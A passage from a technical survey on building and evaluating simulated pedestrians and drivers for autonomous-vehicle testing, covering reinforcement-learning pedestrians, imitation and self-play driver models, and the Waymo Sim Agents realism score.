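People do not fully trust any single glance, so both models combine glances with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the car's current position, then averages that prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose it predicts that the car is 27 metres away, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the new measurement is 31 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres. The measurement gets a weight of 2² / (2² + 4²), or one fifth, so the new estimate is 27.8 metres. The estimate improves with repeated glances.

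### The Aalto pedestrian

The Aalto pedestrian appeared earlier as an example of a decision process, with four actions and a new choice every 0.3 seconds. It walks at 1.2 metres per second, runs at 3 and steps back at 2. When it changes its mind, its body responds after a random delay that averages 0.35 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second travels 3.5 metres in that time. The full reward has seven parts:

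| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the far side | +40 |
| Colliding with a vehicle | −120 |
| Every 0.1 seconds that pass | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1 per cent of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

The last item adds up to only 5 points over a whole crossing. It is there to help the pedestrian learn, since without it the pedestrian would get no positive reward until it first reached the other side.

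Wang, Ebel and colleagues trained the pedestrian on one CARLA map, at randomly chosen crossings of different widths. Between 35 and 45 vehicles drove around the map, with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h. The researchers set the vehicles not to yield to pedestrians, so that the pedestrian could not count on drivers to give way. Vehicles still slowed for traffic lights and queues, which gave the pedestrian some experience of braking cars. The pedestrian could not see the lights. Each attempt ended after 60 seconds if the pedestrian had neither crossed nor collided with a vehicle.

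### Hesitation, retreat and impatience

The design has no rule that makes the pedestrian hesitate, but hesitating can increase its expected reward. Waiting for one more decision loses 0.06 points for time. Training also values later rewards 1 per cent less per step, so delaying the 40 points loses about 0.4 more, if one step is one decision. A collision instead of a successful crossing loses 160 points. Another look at the traffic is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a collision by about 0.3 percentage points, which it can easily do when the pedestrian is unsure how far away a car is.

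The same uncertainty explains why the pedestrian sometimes turns back. It may step out because it believes a car is far enough away, then revise its estimate as the car comes nearer. Suppose the lane is 3.5 metres wide. At 1 metre from the kerb, stepping back takes 0.5 seconds and running across takes 0.8, so going back is safer. At 2.5 metres, stepping back takes 1.25 seconds and running across takes 0.3, so running is safer. In both cases, the penalty for running or stepping back is tiny compared with the 120 points lost in a collision.

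Wang, Ebel and colleagues attribute impatience to time pressure, but a constant penalty per second would not by itself make a pedestrian accept a gap that it had rejected earlier, because the time already spent waiting is lost whether or not it crosses. The 60-second limit is a more likely cause. The pedestrian can observe how much time has passed, and as the limit approaches, it has fewer chances left to earn the 40 points.

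All these explanations are interpretations of the design, because the researchers did not retrain the pedestrian with one limit or reward removed at a time to see what produces each behaviour. They also chose the parts of the model with human behaviour in mind. For instance, the pedestrian could retreat only because they had included stepping back among its actions.

### Ten behaviours

The researchers then tested for ten behaviours that earlier studies had found in people. They tested for some by looking at 6,000 encounters with ordinary simulated traffic, and for others by staging the same situation about 100 times.

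| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Hesitating before stepping out | more common in denser traffic (odds × 11.7 per level) |
| Growing impatient | eventually accepted a gap it had first refused |
| Judging time to arrival | accepted more gaps when the car would take longer to arrive |
| Responding to speed | accepted more gaps in front of faster cars with the same time to arrival |
| Responding to a slower yielding car | set off earlier |
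| Responding to a car that stops further back | set off earlier for a stop 8 metres away than 4 metres away |
| Breaking off a crossing | more common in denser traffic (odds × 2.8) |
| Running or stepping back on the road | stepping back more common in denser traffic (odds × 2.3), running barely (× 1.1) |
| Crossing all lanes in one go | less common in denser traffic |
| Crossing in stages | more common in denser traffic (odds × 2.3) |

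All ten results are in the same direction as the human findings. In the researchers' comparison, no other model covers more than four of the ten. They list three for CARLA's walker: hesitating, breaking off a crossing and crossing in one go.

Some of the results are weaker than the table suggests. The last two rows report the same measurement, since any crossing not made in one go counts as staged. The increase in running is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The impatience test plots the share of pedestrians who have accepted a gap so far, which cannot fall. Even if pedestrians had a constant 10 per cent chance of accepting each gap, the share would rise from 10 per cent after one gap to 19 per cent after two and 27 per cent after three.

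Another problem with the density results is that hesitation can itself push an encounter into a denser category. The researchers counted traffic as light if no more than two different vehicles passed within 15 metres of the crossing during an encounter, and as dense if at least eight did. A pedestrian who hesitates stays longer, so more vehicles go by, which probably explains part of the very strong link between hesitation and density.

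The comparison with people also mostly tested the direction of effects. The researchers compared the simulated pedestrian's gap acceptance and responses to yielding cars with human data from an earlier experiment. The patterns matched but the exact timings did not, partly because the starting positions and vehicle movements differed. A planner that must predict whether someone will step out in front of a car 3 seconds away needs a closer match.

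### Ten thousand crossings

The Aalto pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3 per cent of 10,000 attempts, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2 per cent, and collided with a vehicle in 7.5 per cent. CARLA's own walker collided in 23.3 per cent of 2,000 attempts in the same traffic.

The Aalto pedestrian is clearly better at avoiding cars, but it still collides on 7.5 per cent of crossings, far more often than a real pedestrian would. Some of these collisions probably happen because the cars never give way, which leaves the pedestrian solely responsible for avoiding them. The collision rate matters to developers because a planner trained with this pedestrian may adapt to its mistakes.

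On a new map, the simulated pedestrian's success rate barely changed, at 82.1 per cent, but its collision rate rose to 9.5 per cent. More training on that map raised the success rate to 86.3 per cent and lowered the collision rate to 8.2 per cent, still slightly above the original rate.

The researchers also moved the pedestrian to a simulated setting with slower, lighter traffic and drivers who often gave way. After further training there, it hesitated less, seldom ran or stepped back, and mostly walked straight across. This is an advantage over a fixed script because a developer could adapt one pedestrian to the customs of several cities. So far, though, the researchers have invented the customs, and nobody has compared the adapted pedestrian with people in a particular city.

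### A pedestrian and a driver trained together

In the Aalto study, only the pedestrian learns. CARLA's traffic program drives the vehicles, and the researchers choose in advance how readily the vehicles give way. On a real street, drivers and pedestrians adjust to each other. Wang, Dogar and Markkula modelled both sides by training two policies at once, one for a pedestrian and one for a human driver. This gives each party its own abilities and reward, unlike self-play with a single shared policy.

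The researchers based the simulation on a zebra crossing without traffic lights in Leeds. The recordings included 311 pedestrians walking in the chosen direction and 49,167 vehicles in the nearest lane. The researchers kept only encounters between one pedestrian and one vehicle, with nobody else likely to influence them. That left 77 encounters, of which 34 lasted the required 6 seconds.

The two policies learned from rewards rather than by copying these encounters. The recordings supplied only realistic starting positions and speeds. The pedestrian and the driver each earned 40 points for getting past the other, minus half a point for every second taken, and lost 40 in a collision. The pedestrian also gained points for moving forward and lost some for walking outside the crossing. The driver lost 30 points for failing to give way to a pedestrian near the kerb.

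To find out which human limits mattered, the researchers trained four versions:

- **No limits:** both parties know each other's position and speed exactly and can change their own movement at once.
- **Visual limits:** both see with errors and use a Kalman filter. The pedestrian also chooses where to look, and sees less accurately away from the centre of its gaze.
- **Motor limits:** the pedestrian can change speed only between steps, and changing speed takes effort that costs points. The driver's acceleration catches up gradually with the acceleration the driver intends.
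- **Both:** all of these together.

People differ in how well they see and how readily they speed up, so the Leeds model draws each simulated person's limits from a range, whereas all Aalto pedestrians have the same limits. The researchers chose the ranges that made the simulated encounters most similar to the recorded ones, using a likelihood score that covers speeds, distances and who passed first.

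For comparison, they also trained a behaviour-cloning model to copy the recorded movements directly. They then ran every model from the start of each recorded encounter. Lower is better for every number in the table below.

| Measure | Cloning | No limits | Visual | Motor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.28 | 3.19 | 2.42 |
| Average position error (m) | 5.92 | 5.17 | 4.60 | 5.61 | 2.87 |
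| Final position error (m) | 11.54 | 11.79 | 11.36 | 9.41 | 5.41 |

The version with both motor and visual limits came closest to the recordings on every measure. Either kind alone helped little, and motor limits alone increased the average position error. Without motor limits, the pedestrian could dash across without penalty, so it always went first and the driver never needed to slow down. With motor limits, both slowed down as they approached, as people do, but the driver braked too early and too sharply. Adding imperfect eyesight made the braking gentler.

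Combining the two limits also affected where the pedestrian looked, although it earned no reward for looking anywhere in particular. With both limits, the pedestrian tended to watch the oncoming car. With visual limits alone, it mostly looked ahead, presumably because it crossed too fast for the car to matter. Realistic gaze would be useful for training a planner because many systems that predict whether someone will cross use the person's head direction.

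The cloning model was a weak baseline because it had only 34 encounters to learn from, and imitation learning usually needs much more data. It came last on two of the three measures even though the researchers trained and tested it on the same encounters, which would normally favour it. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the comparison with a third of the data held back for testing each time. The result suggests that building human limits into a model can make up for a shortage of recordings, but it does not show how the Leeds model would compare with a cloning model trained on thousands of encounters.

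### Who goes first

Even the best Leeds version was wrong by 5.41 metres at the end of an encounter, which is more than the length of most cars. In recorded encounters where the car had gone first, the simulated pedestrian usually went first instead. When the simulated car did go first, it drove more aggressively than the real driver had. The cloning model handled encounters where the car went first quite well, but in others its car stopped for no reason after the pedestrian had crossed.

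The reward may be partly responsible. A simulated driver loses 30 points for failing to give way, the same as for waiting a minute, so it has a strong reason to let the pedestrian go first. The researchers set this penalty and the time penalty by hand. They tried to estimate some of these values from the recordings, but this made training slower and less stable.

A planner has to work out who goes first at a crossing. If it trained with this simulated pedestrian, it would encounter too few people who wait for the car to pass, and it might learn to stop when a real pedestrian expected it to continue.

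The simulated driver's reward also has no penalty for harsh braking or acceleration, and its speed sometimes fluctuated unrealistically. The real zebra crossing is raised and works as a speed bump, but the main simulation leaves out the bump. When the researchers added one, the simulated drivers either ignored it or stopped in front of it.

### What a planner would still be missing

The Aalto pedestrian can cross several lanes of moving traffic, but the drivers it meets do not learn from their encounters with it. The Leeds pedestrian meets a driver that has learned alongside it, but only one driver at a time, in a single lane at a single site. Neither model includes groups of pedestrians, such as friends who cross together or strangers who follow the first person to step out. Neither pedestrian responds to traffic signals, so a developer would have to add that behaviour before using either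 one at most city junctions.

Neither team has trained an autonomous vehicle's planner against its pedestrians, although both propose it. The Leeds study models a human driver, with human eyesight and delays. An autonomous car would see and react differently, so the pedestrian might need retraining to deal with it. The Aalto pedestrian is closer to practical use because it already runs inside CARLA and needs only a starting point and a destination from the developer.

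## Building simulated drivers

The simulated driver from Leeds can give way to a pedestrian, but it was trained in only one lane at one crossing. A planner that has to merge, turn across traffic or pass a parked van needs many simulated drivers around it that respond to one another. Simulators commonly control these drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula. Newer methods learn to drive from recordings, practice in simulation, or both.

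### What car-following leaves out

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets only a simulated car's speed, so the simulator needs a separate program to steer the car along its lane. The model does not include lane-change decisions, and it cannot simulate negotiation between drivers because its formula uses only the vehicle directly ahead.

An IDM driver with Distelzweig and colleagues' settings, following another car at a steady 10 metres per second, keeps a gap of about 18 metres. If a car in the next lane signals and drifts towards the gap, a human driver might ease off to let it in or speed up to keep it out, but the IDM driver does neither. Once the car has moved in, 6 metres ahead, the formula gives a braking rate of 6.3 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. A planner trained to merge in this traffic would never meet a driver who refused to make room.

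In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) add that rule-based drivers often accelerate in physically impossible ways or block one another in complicated encounters.

Changing the settings adds some variety. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) created ten IDM planners for tests this way. At 10 metres per second, the "defensive" version has a desired gap of 29 metres to a car moving at the same speed, compared with 9.5 metres for the "emergency" version. Despite this difference, both versions are limited to the same behaviours.

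### Predicting the next half-second

Recordings contain the lane changes and negotiation that the formula lacks. To learn from them, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, adapted the method behind large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. SMART predicts movements instead:

1. The researchers cut the recorded paths of all road users into half-second pieces and grouped similar pieces together. One piece from each group became a motion token, such as "5 metres straight ahead" or "4 metres ahead, bending left".
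2. They cut the map into pieces of at most 5 metres and turned these into tokens as well.
3. For each agent, a neural network takes in the agent's earlier tokens, the nearby road and the movements of other agents within 50 metres. It then gives every motion token a probability.
4. The simulator picks a token for each agent according to these probabilities, moves all the agents, and repeats the process.

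Training raises the probability of the token that matches what the recorded road user did next. The loss is −ln p, where p is that probability, so it falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.9.

Using probabilities preserves the variety in human driving. If 70 per cent of drivers in a given situation stay in their lane and 30 per cent change, repeated simulations will contain both choices in about those proportions. A model that predicted the average movement would steer between the lanes. SMART agents also react to one another, because each prediction depends on what the others have just done. But they respond only every half second, during which a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres.

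A version with 7 million parameters takes less than 15 milliseconds per step. It also transfers to unfamiliar roads. After training only on nuPlan, it scored 0.72 on Waymo recordings using the Sim Agents realism score. This score measures how closely simulated movement matches recorded movement, from 0 to 1.

SMART's main weakness is covariate shift, which is common in imitation learning. A car that heads 2 degrees off course and never corrects is 2.8 metres off its path after 80 metres, enough to put it in the next lane or over the kerb. Wu and colleagues warn that such errors can build up until agents collide or leave the road.

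Some researchers reduce the problem by adding mistakes to the training data. They sometimes replace the correct token with a similar one, which puts the car slightly out of place. They then work out the next correct token from that wrong position, which teaches the model to recover.

This kind of recovery training does not remove the problem. Chang and colleagues trained and tested their own SMART model, which had a collision rate of 17 per cent and left the road in 13 per cent of cases.

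### Fine-tuning in closed loop

Another remedy is to let a trained model drive in simulation and correct its actions. At each step, CAT-K ("closest among top K") takes the K tokens that the model rates most probable and selects the one that stays nearest to the recorded path. The model therefore trains from positions that its own choices led to, with the recorded path still as the target. In Chang and colleagues' tests, CAT-K cut the collision rate to 6 per cent and the off-road rate to 9 per cent.

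CAT-K keeps pulling the simulated car back to one recorded path, even when a person would do something else. If the car is already in a dangerous position, returning abruptly to that path could be the least realistic choice. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield et al., 2026) therefore fine-tunes a SMART model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the Sim Agents realism score.

That score normally rates 32 simulations of a scene together, so it does not reveal which of them made the group more or less realistic. Ahmadi and colleagues recalculate the score with each simulation left out in turn:

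reward for simulation i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without simulation i

Training uses four simulations per scene. Suppose the realism scores with each simulation left out in turn are 0.78, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78, which average 0.78. Leaving out the second lowers the score, so that simulation made the group more realistic and gets a reward of 0.01. The third made the group less realistic, so its reward is -0.01. The other two get zero. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

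One pass of this training raised the realism score on Waymo's test scenes from 0.7824 to 0.7867, compared with 0.7856 for CAT-K. The gain is consistent across the groups of features that make up the score, but it is small. The training also rewarded this same score, which the researchers acknowledge is an imperfect measure of realism.

Their comparison of rewards may be more useful to a developer. The original model scored 0.7804 for realism on a separate set of scenes. Rewarding agents only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the score to 0.7786. Rewarding closeness to the recorded path left it almost unchanged at 0.7801, and the leave-one-out reward raised it to 0.7830.

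In *ForSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tune simulated drivers in CARLA. They start with an imitation model that proposes several paths for each car, with different routes and speeds. The training program simulates what would happen on each path and scores it step by step with a reward for normal driving. It then makes paths that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

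ForSim takes this procedure and its reward from RIFT, an earlier system by the same researchers, and changes only the simulated look-ahead. In RIFT, the cars respond to one another only in the first step, whereas in ForSim every car updates its plan at each step. The car under training chooses the new plan closest to the path being tested. If it chose the most probable plan instead, all the tests would drift towards the same behaviour.

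| Measure | Imitation only | RIFT | ForSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per kilometre | 5.06 ± 2.69 | 6.83 ± 2.62 | 3.95 ± 1.57 |
| Progress along the route | 564 | 995 | 1,005 |
| Time with uncomfortable acceleration | 56% | 77% | 57% |

ForSim had fewer collisions and a smoother ride than RIFT, without losing progress. The collision figures come from only three training runs, and their ranges overlap. A simpler variant, which predicts the other cars' paths once without updating them, had slightly fewer collisions than ForSim, at 3.41 per kilometre, but its cars left the road more often. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that updating the other cars' paths prevents collisions. All the versions crashed far more often than human drivers do.

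### Self-play and the divergence penalty

Imitation models start with human habits but must learn to drive safely in closed loop. Self-play has the opposite problem, because nothing in it makes the drivers behave like humans. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that such drivers have no reason to prefer one side of the road. They may also pass much closer to one another than people would find comfortable, since each encounters only copies of itself.

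A developer can add rewards for human habits one by one. GigaFlow, a large self-play system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms. The alternative is to train a second policy to imitate people, and penalise the self-play policy for departing from it:

objective = expected total reward − β × D

D = Σ h(a) × ln( h(a) / p(a) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum covers every action a the driver could take, where h(a) is the probability that the human-imitating policy takes that action and p(a) is the probability that the policy in training takes it. D is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it grows quickly if the policy in training almost never takes an action that people often take. The weight β sets how much the divergence counts against the reward.

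Suppose two cars reach a junction together. The human-imitating policy brakes in 80 per cent of such cases and goes in 20 per cent, but going first earns 1 point more than braking. For this single decision, the best policy depends on β as follows:

| β | Chance of braking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 78% |

When β is zero, only the reward matters and the driver always goes. When β is very large, the reward hardly matters, so the driver brakes almost exactly as often as the imitation policy and also copies its mistakes.

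### Human-Regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced this method to driving simulation as Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), which extends the learning algorithm PPO. They trained the imitation policy on just 30 minutes of driving, taken from 200 recorded scenes. Self-play then ran in the same 200 scenes, with up to 43 cars at once. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. The researchers tried nine weights for the penalty, from 0.001 to 0.2, and got the best results with 0.06.

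To test how the simulated drivers handled human traffic, the researchers placed them one at a time in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes where every other car followed its recorded path.

| Outcome | Self-play only (β = 0) | HR-PPO | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 67.4% | 76.3% | 44.0% |
| Collided | 27.3% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Left the road | 7.0% | 9.3% | 19.1% |

The last column shows the policy that a very large β would reproduce. It hit other cars no more often than HR-PPO did, but it drove off the road twice as often and reached its destination in fewer than half of the tests. With the penalty, HR-PPO collided about half as often as pure self-play and could still reach its destination. Some of the remaining collisions were probably unavoidable, because a recorded car cannot brake for a simulated one.

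The benefit depends on how the other cars are driven. When copies of the same policy controlled every car in the training scenes, HR-PPO had a collision rate of 3.0 per cent and pure self-play 4.0 per cent. But the order reversed when the researchers repeated the training ten times on a smaller set of scenes, with averages of 5.0 per cent for HR-PPO and 3.3 per cent for pure self-play. The penalty helps drivers fit in with cars that move as people drive, partly by making them keep a greater distance, but it apparently does not make them better at avoiding their own copies.

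HR-PPO also corrected many of the imitation policy's mistakes. The conversion of recorded movements into the simulator's steering and acceleration commands was imprecise, so replaying those commands sent about 12 per cent of randomly chosen cars off the road. HR-PPO drivers learned not to copy many of these errors, because leaving the road lost them the point for arriving.

### Sixty years of practice

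HR-PPO trained for five days on a slow simulator and was still improving when training stopped. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea in the PufferDrive simulator with about 140 times as much practice, equal to 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They again used 30 minutes of human driving for the imitation policy.

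A collision counted as the simulated driver's fault if the driver was moving towards a vehicle in front. The comparison below again uses recorded traffic.

| Driver | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without the penalty | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART with CAT-K, trained on 52 days of driving | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The SMART model resembled the recordings most closely but caused more than twice as many collisions as self-play with the penalty, so the most realistic model is not necessarily the safest. The penalty also made crashes less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) fell from 23.3 per cent to 2.0 per cent.

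Part of the improvement came from slower driving. Reinforcement learning usually values earlier rewards more, so drivers without the penalty rushed to their destinations in an average of 3.8 seconds. Drivers with the penalty took 6.4 seconds, kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions.

The method needs more recorded data than the 30 minutes of human driving, because self-play also used maps, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14 per cent. Adding more human driving for the imitation policy made little difference. The collision rate was 0.6 per cent with three hours and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours.

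The choice of human drivers may limit variety too. All the human examples came from expert drivers in Waymo's own cars, so they probably include little of the impatience and inattention that a planner will meet on ordinary streets. The method also performs worse where drivers have to coordinate closely. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

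### Training a small driver with a large model

Chang and colleagues replaced the simple imitation policy with a SMART model that had learned from about 500,000 scenes and was fine-tuned by CAT-K. In their system, SPACER, this large model guides a much smaller self-play policy. During training, the large model receives the whole scene and rates every action each driver could take, while the small policy receives only what is within 50 metres of its own car. After training, the simulator can run without the large model.

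SPACER reverses the divergence, putting the policy's own probabilities first in the formula. The penalty is then largest when a driver does something that people almost never do. A smaller, optional reward term scores each action by its probability under the large model.

| Driver | Realism score | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without the penalty | 0.710 | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 212 |
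| SPACER | 0.741 | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 22.5 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 22.5 |

SPACER's policy has about 65,000 parameters, against 3.2 million for the SMART model, and runs more than nine times as fast on the same type of graphics processor. It is somewhat less realistic than its guide, but Chang and colleagues report that it collides and leaves the road less often.

The researchers also tested the training with different parts included. An ordinary reward for reaching the destination gave a realism score of 0.70. Adding the divergence penalty raised the score to 0.73, while adding only the points for probable actions lowered it slightly to 0.69. Those points encourage a driver to repeat the most probable action, which reduces variety, whereas the penalty preserves the spread of human choices. When they kept the penalty but removed the reward for reaching the destination, realism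 rose to 0.74.

The guide could be fairly poor. A model with only 0.3 million parameters and a realism score of 0.64 still produced drivers that scored 0.73. This fits Cornelisse and Vinitsky's finding that practice in simulation can correct a weak imitation policy.

In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths. Chang and colleagues trained another version that also controlled them, which scored 0.729 for pedestrian and cyclist movement, compared with 0.648 for self-play without the penalty. The score does not measure whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crossings, so it provides little evidence about whether they cross roads as people do.

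### Drivers that follow written instructions

Recordings contain few examples of rare events, such as a driver who stops in the road to collect a dropped parcel, so methods that learn from recordings are unlikely to produce such events on request. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, to play the people in these events. Developers write an instruction that describes who a person is and what they want. Every two seconds, the model receives this instruction, a picture and a written description of the surroundings, and the result of its last action. It then chooses what to do next.

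For a driver, the language model chooses a manoeuvre such as changing lane, parking or setting off. The simulator's route planner works out the path, and the IDM controls the speed. If there is no room for the manoeuvre, the simulator rejects it and returns the reason to the model. The researchers' no-collision score was 0.905 when the model only chose manoeuvres, compared with 0.507 when it operated the steering and acceleration directly and 0.285 when it had to draw the car's path itself.

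The team wrote more than 50 types of scene and placed them on real streets from nuPlan to make over 230 scenes. In one type, pedestrians dash across the road to catch a bus. In others, a police officer directs traffic, or the ego vehicle has to decide whether to sound its horn. The researchers checked ten types automatically and found that the agents followed their instructions in 88.9 per cent of runs. With a smaller language model, the agents did so in 65.3 per cent.

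These checks measure whether agents follow instructions, but a simulated driver can follow an instruction in ways that no person would. The researchers compared movement with recordings only for pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians averaged 2.04 metres per second, against 0.97 in the recordings. Some of the difference may be deliberate, since several scenes call for people in a hurry.

The other obstacle is computing time. Testing one planner three times with live agents took 15.1 hours on eight graphics cards, or more than a minute per run. For a separate group of scenes, the researchers generated the agents' movements once and replayed them for every planner. That test took 1.5 hours, but the agents no longer responded to the ego vehicle, and the surrounding cars were ordinary IDM drivers. Live agents of this kind are too slow for training and suit small, carefully chosen tests.

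### Choosing a method

The methods overlap. SPACER learns from a SMART model, and the language-model drivers use the IDM to control their speed. Realism scores from different studies are a poor guide to choosing between the methods, because the tests differ. For example, SMART with CAT-K scored 0.755, 0.766 and 0.786 in three of the studies above.

| Method | Data needed | Reactivity | Variety | Speed | Typical failure |
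|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | a few settings | only to the vehicle ahead | only through settings | very fast | brakes abruptly, gets stuck |
| Imitation (SMART) | weeks of recorded driving | to nearby agents, every half-second | wide, if the recordings are | about 22 scenes a second | small errors build up to a crash |
| Closed-loop fine-tuning | the same, plus practice in simulation | as before, with better recovery from errors | wide, unless the reward narrows it | same as the original model | improves the score more than the driving |
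| Self-play without a penalty | maps and starting positions | to nearby agents, several times a second | little, since all drivers share one set of habits | about 212 scenes a second | rushes, misjudges human drivers |
| Self-play with a penalty | the same, plus 30 minutes of driving or a large imitation model | to nearby agents, several times a second | limited by the human examples | about 212 scenes a second | crashes more in crowded, interactive scenes |
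| Vision-language agents | written instructions and a ready-made model | a new decision every two seconds | as wide as the instructions | over a minute per run | follows instructions in unhuman ways |

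## Measuring how realistic the simulated people are

A developer choosing among these simulated pedestrians and drivers needs to know how closely they match real people. "Realistic" can refer to at least five properties, and an agent can have one without the others.

| Property | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|
| Matching one recorded path | Measure the distance between simulated and recorded positions |
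| Matching the spread of human behaviour | Run many simulations and compare how often each speed, gap and so on occurs |
| Reproducing known behavioural effects | Check for specific habits, such as the ten crossing behaviours used to test the Aalto pedestrian |
| Responding plausibly to actions never recorded | Change what the ego vehicle does and compare the agent's reaction with a person's |
| Covering rare people and events | Look for distracted drivers, near misses and other unusual cases |

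Under log replay, a simulated driver matches the recorded path perfectly and gets the top mark on the main benchmark for the spread of behaviour, but it cannot respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), who introduced this benchmark in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, warn that replay makes drivers seem much more aggressive than they are, because replayed cars never give way. They consider IDM drivers too accommodating.

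### Distance from one recorded path

The oldest measure is average displacement error, or ADE. It is the average distance between where the simulated person is and where the recorded person was at the same moment:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ | simulated position at step t − recorded position at step t |

The sum covers all T time steps. The measure is easy to compute and understand, but it treats the recorded action as the only correct one.

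If a real pedestrian waits at the kerb for five seconds while a car passes, a simulated pedestrian who instead crosses at 1.2 metres per second ends up 6 metres away, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 3 metres. Yet crossing may have been reasonable, and another person might have done it. A simulated pedestrian who walks 1.5 metres into the road and then stands still in front of the car has a lower ADE, of 1.3 metres.

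The measure also discourages variety. If 70 per cent of people wait in this situation and 30 per cent cross, a model that always waits has an expected ADE of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 metres. A model that waits and crosses in the same proportions as people is more realistic, but it will disagree with the recording 42 per cent of the time, so its expected ADE is worse, at 1.26 metres.

Researchers often use the minimum ADE instead, which counts only the simulation closest to the recorded path. This removes the penalty for variety but doesn't measure how often each action occurs. If each scene is simulated 32 times, a pedestrian who crosses 90 per cent of the time will wait at least once in about 97 per cent of scenes. The minimum ADE would hardly distinguish this reckless pedestrian from one who crosses 30 per cent of the time.

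In the 2023 challenge, ADE and the realism score ranked some models differently. The winner, MVTE, had a higher realism score than a model called MTR+++ (0.645 against 0.608), even though its ADE was worse (3.86 metres against 2.13). Minimum ADE matched the score's ranking more often, but not always. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the SMART imitation model came within 1.84 metres of the recorded path in its closest simulation, while their self-play drivers, SPACER, came within only 4.10 metres but scored higher for realism.

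### How the Sim Agents score works

The realism scores in the previous section come from Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. It aims to measure whether simulated traffic has the same spread of behaviour as real traffic. The obstacle is that each recorded situation has only one outcome, so nobody knows what else the people in it might have done. The challenge therefore measures how probable the recorded outcome is according to the simulations. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes the procedure:

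1. **Simulate.** From about one second of recorded movement and a map, the entrant simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times. The entrant controls every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, including the car that made the recording.
2. **Measure features.** Software measures each agent's movement (speed, acceleration and turning), its interactions (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision) and its position on the map (distance to the road edge, leaving the road and running red lights).
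3. **Build distributions.** For each agent and feature, the software sorts the values from all 32 simulations into bins and works out the share in each bin.
4. **Look up the recording.** The software finds the bin that contains the recorded value at each step. It averages the shares of these bins on a logarithmic scale, which gives a likelihood between 0 and 1.
5. **Combine.** A weighted average of the likelihoods gives the score for the scene, and the average over all scenes gives the final score. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other feature.

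A car might drive at about 10 metres per second for four seconds and then take a corner at about 5 metres per second for another four. If 40 per cent of the simulated speeds fall in the bin containing 10 metres per second and 30 per cent in the bin containing 5, the likelihood for speed is √(0.4 × 0.3), or about 0.35.

The distributions combine all 8 seconds, so a simulated driver can brake a second later than the recorded one without losing points. This also means a perfect copy of the recording does not score 1. For example, if half of the copied car's speeds fall in each of two bins, its likelihood is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. Montali and colleagues therefore treat the score of a replayed recording as the practical maximum.

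The method rewards variety, unlike ADE. With the same underlying model, 32 varied simulations scored 11 per cent higher than 32 identical ones.

### The latest results

Waymo is not holding a formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards still accept entries, according to its *Challenges* page. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results on the 2025 version of the score, which added red-light violations. The top two models in that comparison, TrajTok and SMART-R1, predict motion tokens, as SMART does.

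| Agent | Movement | Interaction | Map | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its last speed and direction | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.4940 | 0.8109 | 0.9194 | 0.7855 |
| Replayed recording | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 | 0.8330 |

RLFTSim, the SMART model that Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned with the score itself as the reward, is slightly ahead at 0.7867.

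The leading models score about 89 per cent of the way from the crude agent in the first row to the replayed recording. Their scores differ very little. TrajTok and SMART-R1 are 0.0003 apart, about the same as the standard error that Ahmadi and colleagues report for their own models on a separate set of scenes, so a developer would have no reason to choose between them on this basis. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that scores may be levelling off partly because the measure is inadequate, rather than because the simulated drivers are nearly perfect.

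### What the score leaves out

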